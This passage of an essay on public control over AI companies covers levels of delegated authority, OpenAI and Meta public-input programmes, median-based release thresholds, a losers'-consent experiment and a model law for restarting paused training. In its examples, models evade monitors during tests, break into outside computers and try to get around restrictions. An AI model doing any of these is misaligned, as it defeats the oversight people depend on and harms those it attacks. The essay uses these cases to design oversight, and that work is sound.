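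| 3 | A public process, with no veto if the rules are feasible, legal and within its remit | A charter, contract or law that outsiders can enforce |
| 4 | As at level 3, but the process starts automatically, for example whenever the company is about to release a model | A record of processes that started without the company's approval |
| 5 | Public bodies that check each other, and also decide when and how such processes run | A change to the process that the company opposed but could not stop |

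From level 3 upwards, the most convincing evidence that an assembly has power is a decision that the company disliked but carried out. If the assembly always agrees with the company, nobody can tell whether it has any power.

A company can give the public different levels of authority over different decisions, such as a limited say over releases and full control over how its chatbot discusses elections. It can also make a decision binding for only two years, or only until a model passes a certain test.

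Ovadya and colleagues don't think a higher level is always better, because a company can bind itself to a badly made decision. They suggest checking whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the company can bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. A company that gave binding power to an online poll full of fake accounts would reach level 3 but would have done better to stay at level 1.

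They think the case for giving up power is strongest when a decision harms or benefits outsiders who can't easily avoid the effects, and those effects are large enough to justify a public process. Safety thresholds for releasing a powerful model are one of their examples. Choosing a chatbot's typeface doesn't require a public assembly because the effects are too small.

### What OpenAI and Meta gave away

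In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) suggested questions such as when a chatbot may give medical advice and how it should discuss public figures. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. OpenAI limited the grants to questions about how models behave, so they did not cover whether to train or release them. It also said the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding".

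Nearly 1,000 teams applied for OpenAI's grants for democratic input to AI. According to *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), one winner produced guidelines that each had the support of more than 72 per cent of Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccines. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. In response, OpenAI set up a team to build public input into its models, but it remained free to ignore any or all of the rules participants had written.

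OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public opinion with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and OpenAI looked for disagreements between the two sets of rankings. OpenAI didn't ask the participants to read the Spec.

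The participants and the model agreed about 80 per cent of the time. This is less impressive if OpenAI was comparing pairs of answers, because random choices would then agree half the time. OpenAI also notes that the model had already been trained on human preference data, so it may have agreed with people for reasons that had little to do with the Spec. Most disagreements were about politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

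OpenAI's staff and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Participants were more willing than OpenAI to allow erotica for adults and political messages tailored to particular audiences, and OpenAI adopted neither change at the time. Its worry about the political messages was reasonable, because someone who judges a single answer doesn't see what a million tailored ones could do. But OpenAI alone decided whether that worry should prevail, and it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The exercise was therefore at level 1. To reach level 2, OpenAI could have published its grounds for refusal beforehand and accepted every proposal they did not rule out.

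Meta has held larger consultations, called Community Forums. In 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should give advice and interact with people. The series also includes the later forum on AI agents, held with Stanford in five other countries. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, put the forums at level 1 because they only inform the company's policies and products. Meta can adopt the answers it likes and ignore the rest. Outsiders can judge a forum's influence only if Meta says what it changed because of the forum and what it refused to change.

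Meta gave up more power to its Oversight Board, a group of outside specialists who review its decisions to remove or keep posts. Ovadya and colleagues put the board's rulings on individual posts at level 4, because they are regular and binding, but its advice on general policy at level 1. They point out that Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The board shows that a company can bind itself to outsiders' decisions, but a ruling on one post costs Meta almost nothing, while a ruling that delayed a model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

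In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presented collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. The companies had begun to ask the public how a model should talk, but not whether to train it. OpenAI decided by itself to pause training that September and restart it in October, and Anthropic also decided by itself to delay its next model, so these decisions were at level 0.

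Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to share power. Doing so may harm them less than later regulation or a loss of public trust, and it can settle disputes that would otherwise leave their staff unable to act. This argument is plausible for a question such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion, where a company may care less about the answer than about who gets the blame, but much less plausible for pausing training, where the company has a lot to lose. They accept that government action is crucial. Binding public authority over training will probably require a law.

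### Which decisions the public could make

A law would have to specify which decisions it covers. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) follow an AI system from the first idea to daily use and look for choices that people could make together. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

| Stage | A question people could decide together |
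|---|---|
| Authorisation | Should anyone build this system for this purpose, and what must it achieve before release? |
| Data | What may the developer collect, and what must it leave out? |
| Labelling | Which labels should the data have, and what happens if the people who apply them disagree? |
| Architecture (the model's basic design) | How much do low energy use and explainable answers matter? |
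| Objectives | How should the developer weigh accuracy against safety, fairness and cost? |
| Fine-tuning (later training that shapes behaviour) | Which values should the model follow? |
| Release | Has the model met the thresholds? |
| Daily use | Which sources may it consult, and which principle wins if two conflict? |

Few people have a view on a model's architecture, but many may care how much electricity it uses. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that organisations with technical knowledge could represent them on such questions. They also propose requiring separate permission for each use of a general-purpose model, since someone who accepts an AI system that recommends films may not want it to sort job applications.

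Bachmann and colleagues' most useful proposal for release decisions is to set binding thresholds before development begins. Once a developer has spent $1 billion on a model, it has a strong motive to decide that the model is safe enough. They suggest choosing the threshold with methods based on the median, the middle value when people's proposals are put in order, because exaggerated proposals affect it less.

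Suppose five groups propose limits on how often a model may evade its monitors during tests: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 per cent. The median is 1 per cent and the average is 1.72. If the group that wants 5 per cent asks for 50 instead, the average rises to 10.72, but the median stays at 1.

The groups also have to choose which dangers to measure. A developer could happily accept a strict limit on evading monitors if nobody measured break-ins. Bachmann and colleagues know of no research on choosing measures and thresholds together.

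They also warn that treating everyone equally does not guarantee anyone influence, since a system can treat people equally by ignoring them all. One of their tests compares what an AI system does with and without the public's input. A similar test could work for consultations. A company could leave its draft decision with a notary before it asks the public, then publish the draft afterwards so that everyone can see what changed.

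The list of stages covers little of what a developer does with a model inside the company, including tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Whether the losers would accept the result

Any binding decision about AI will disappoint many people. Political scientists call losers' willingness to accept the result as legitimate "losers' consent." *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning about other people's experiences makes losers more accepting.

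Researchers recruited 181 people in the United States from a website for paid research, aiming for a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives. The participants voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and priority for domestic job applicants. About half had given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and opinions. After voting on each proposal, about half of the participants explored a map of people who had given interviews, arranged by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants who used the map had to open the profiles of a likely opponent, a likely supporter and someone in between, and could hear each person talk about their experiences.

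| | Saw the map | Did not see the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an interview | 42 people | 48 people |
| Gave no interview | 44 people | 47 people |

Every participant then learned that they had lost. Fulay and colleagues arranged this because people look hardest at whether a process is fair when they dislike the outcome.

Among people who had not been interviewed, the map increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations. The average person who saw it would have more trust in the outcome than about 76 per cent of those who did not. The map also improved their understanding of the group's decision process by 0.77 standard deviations. It increased their willingness to abide by the decision by only 0.34 standard deviations, which fell just short of statistical significance. The map made people more accepting of the process but barely changed their views on the policies.

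The map worked less well for people who had given an interview, increasing their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. If so, members of a citizens' assembly who give up several weekends may be especially angry when a government or company overrules them.

To make the experiment's false results believable, Fulay and colleagues chose which profiles to put on the map so that average support matched the announced outcome. The voices were real, but they were not a fair sample, and the map still increased people's trust in the outcome. A company could use the same method to win acceptance for a decision it had rigged. One participant who had not seen the map correctly suspected that the vote was "rigged".

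A map of this kind should come with evidence that outsiders can check, such as the full count and a way for voters to confirm that their votes were counted. Participants asked to see who had voted for what, to read the reasons for the result, and to know that someone trustworthy had vetted the process. But they had nothing at stake, since no employer was going to change anyone's wages. Someone who loses a job because of an AI pause may be much harder to win over.

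### What "strong public buy-in" would require

The Statement on Superintelligence, a petition that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions can't settle whether to lift the ban until people agree on how to tell if they have been met. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, raises a similar problem of authority, since somebody would have to set the pace.

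To establish scientific consensus, an expert panel like the one the United Nations created could answer a fixed question, such as how likely people are to lose control of a particular system within ten years. Each of its 40 members would write down an estimate before seeing the others, then publish it with reasons. Consensus might mean that at least 36 of them put the chance below 1 in 10,000, so any five members could block development. That is a strict requirement, but perhaps a suitable one for a step that nobody can reverse. Company researchers know the systems best but have money at stake, so they could give evidence without voting.

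Public buy-in is hard to establish. The results of an opinion poll depend on its wording, and many respondents have hardly thought about the subject. A citizens' assembly gives its members time to think, but most people never take part in one. Countries could have an assembly write a referendum question and summarise the arguments before everyone votes.

If opinions change as quickly as OpenAI's grant teams found, developers could keep asking until they get the answer they want. Suppose each referendum has an independent 20 per cent chance of approving development. Over five referendums, the chance of at least one approval is 67 per cent. If approval requires two votes in favour, six months apart, each attempt has a 4 per cent chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 18 per cent.

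Whether a ban already exists matters as much as the voting rule. If half the public supports development and any change needs 60 per cent, an existing ban will stay but a proposed one will fail. The petition favours those who want to wait. The best argument for this is that a country can lift a ban later but cannot undo the release of a system that escapes control. The best arguments against it are that people may die because of the delay, for example if AI would have found a cure sooner, and that 41 per cent of voters could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

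### An illustration: restarting a paused training run

A decision to restart one training run is smaller and needs a simpler procedure. Suppose a law requires developers to stop training whenever a model gets into outside computers without permission. The law also sets up a standing assembly of 120 people, chosen by lottery, who serve for a year and learn the basics before any case arises. At the start of the year, they set a standard, for example that training may restart only if the chance of serious damage outside the company is below 1 in 1,000 for the rest of the run.

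| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A model breaks into an outside computer. The developer stops training and tells the regulator within 24 hours |
| 1–12 | Three separate teams of evaluators investigate. The regulator appoints them and pays them from a fee on all developers |
| 13 | The evaluators publish their report, with a secret annex for details that could help attackers |
| 14–27 | Forty members of the assembly, chosen by lottery for this case, question the evaluators, the developer and its critics |
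| 28 | The members vote. A restart needs at least 21 votes and may carry conditions. Without them, the pause continues for up to 60 days before another hearing |
| 29–35 | The developer, or anyone the model could harm, may appeal. Training can restart in the meantime unless a judge orders it to wait |

If the members have not voted by day 28, the law should let training restart if all three teams have found that the risk meets the standard. Otherwise, the pause continues for 30 days. The clock stops whenever the developer withholds a record. This rule avoids an automatic restart, which would let the developer gain by handing over its records late, and an indefinite pause, which would let opponents gain by dragging out the hearing.

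Under the emergency rule, the regulator can stop any training run immediately for 72 hours, and a judge can extend this to 14 days. This lets one official on night duty act without first consulting 40 people. That official cannot order a restart, because a mistaken restart may hurt people who had no say in it, which is worse than the money lost to a mistaken stop.

On appeal, judges consider only whether someone broke the rules, for example by hiding evidence or failing to declare a financial interest. They don't estimate the risk themselves. If an appeal succeeds, 40 of the remaining 80 people decide the case within 14 days.

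This procedure would be at level 4, because a break-in leads to a binding decision without anyone having to give permission. It would reach level 5 only if the assembly or another public body also had the power to change the procedure.

### Where the procedure could fail

This procedure takes 28 days, whereas OpenAI restarted training after 11 in the autumn of 2026. If each day of delay costs $10 million, the extra 17 days cost $170 million, which is a high cost for a fault like a wrongly set switch. The assembly could instead decide in advance which faults are minor and, for those, let training restart as soon as all three teams confirm the repair. It would then hold full hearings only if somebody had suffered harm or the evaluators disagreed. Ovadya and colleagues similarly think an automatic process can handle urgent decisions of a familiar kind, but they see emergencies as a reason to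 hand over less power.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a developer will not want 40 strangers to read about weaknesses in its security. Five members could read the confidential annex under oath and tell the other 35 whether the public report is a fair summary, but the 35 would have to trust them. If ten of the 40 are sceptical of the developer and a lottery picks the readers, there is a 22 per cent chance that it picks none of the sceptics. The members could instead choose the readers, with the sceptics entitled to pick at least one. The other sceptics would still have to rely on that person's account of the annex.

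Most members will also be unable to judge whether a repair works. Ovadya and colleagues would leave such technical questions to experts. In this case, evaluators estimate the risk and members decide how much of it to accept. A wrong estimate can still lead members to the wrong decision, and serious accidents are too rare to show quickly which team of evaluators is reliable. The regulator could therefore also ask each team to predict how often common, minor faults will occur, such as how many times a model will try to get around a restriction in the next month. After a year, members would know which teams' predictions to take seriously.

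A developer might try to influence the assembly's members. It would have only two weeks to find and persuade them, and a secret ballot would prevent it from checking whether a bribe had worked. Members might ask the developer's chatbot about the case at home, so they should also have access to a rival's model. The developer has a better chance of influencing the law, because it can spend years lobbying legislators to cut the assembly's budget or narrow its remit. A guaranteed share of the fee on developers would protect the budget, and a rule that only the assembly can loosen the safety standard would protect its remit, but legislators could still repeal the whole law.

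The procedure is weakest against foreign rivals that it does not bind. In response to a similar worry, Ovadya and colleagues argue that people want democracies to stay ahead to protect democratic values, and that governing AI democratically puts those values into practice. They add that good rules may speed up innovation. These arguments do not help much if a careless rival builds a dangerous system first.

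A better reply is that the procedure limits the delay and lets members take rivals into account. If a country's developers are six months ahead, a 28-day pause uses up about 15 per cent of their lead. Members could hear evidence about foreign projects and allow a restart under close supervision if the lead were shrinking. But if the lead is only three weeks, the hearing alone would use it up, and members would know that before they began. They could then weigh the risk freely only if the rival's government had agreed to stop its own developers for the same 28 days and let inspectors check.
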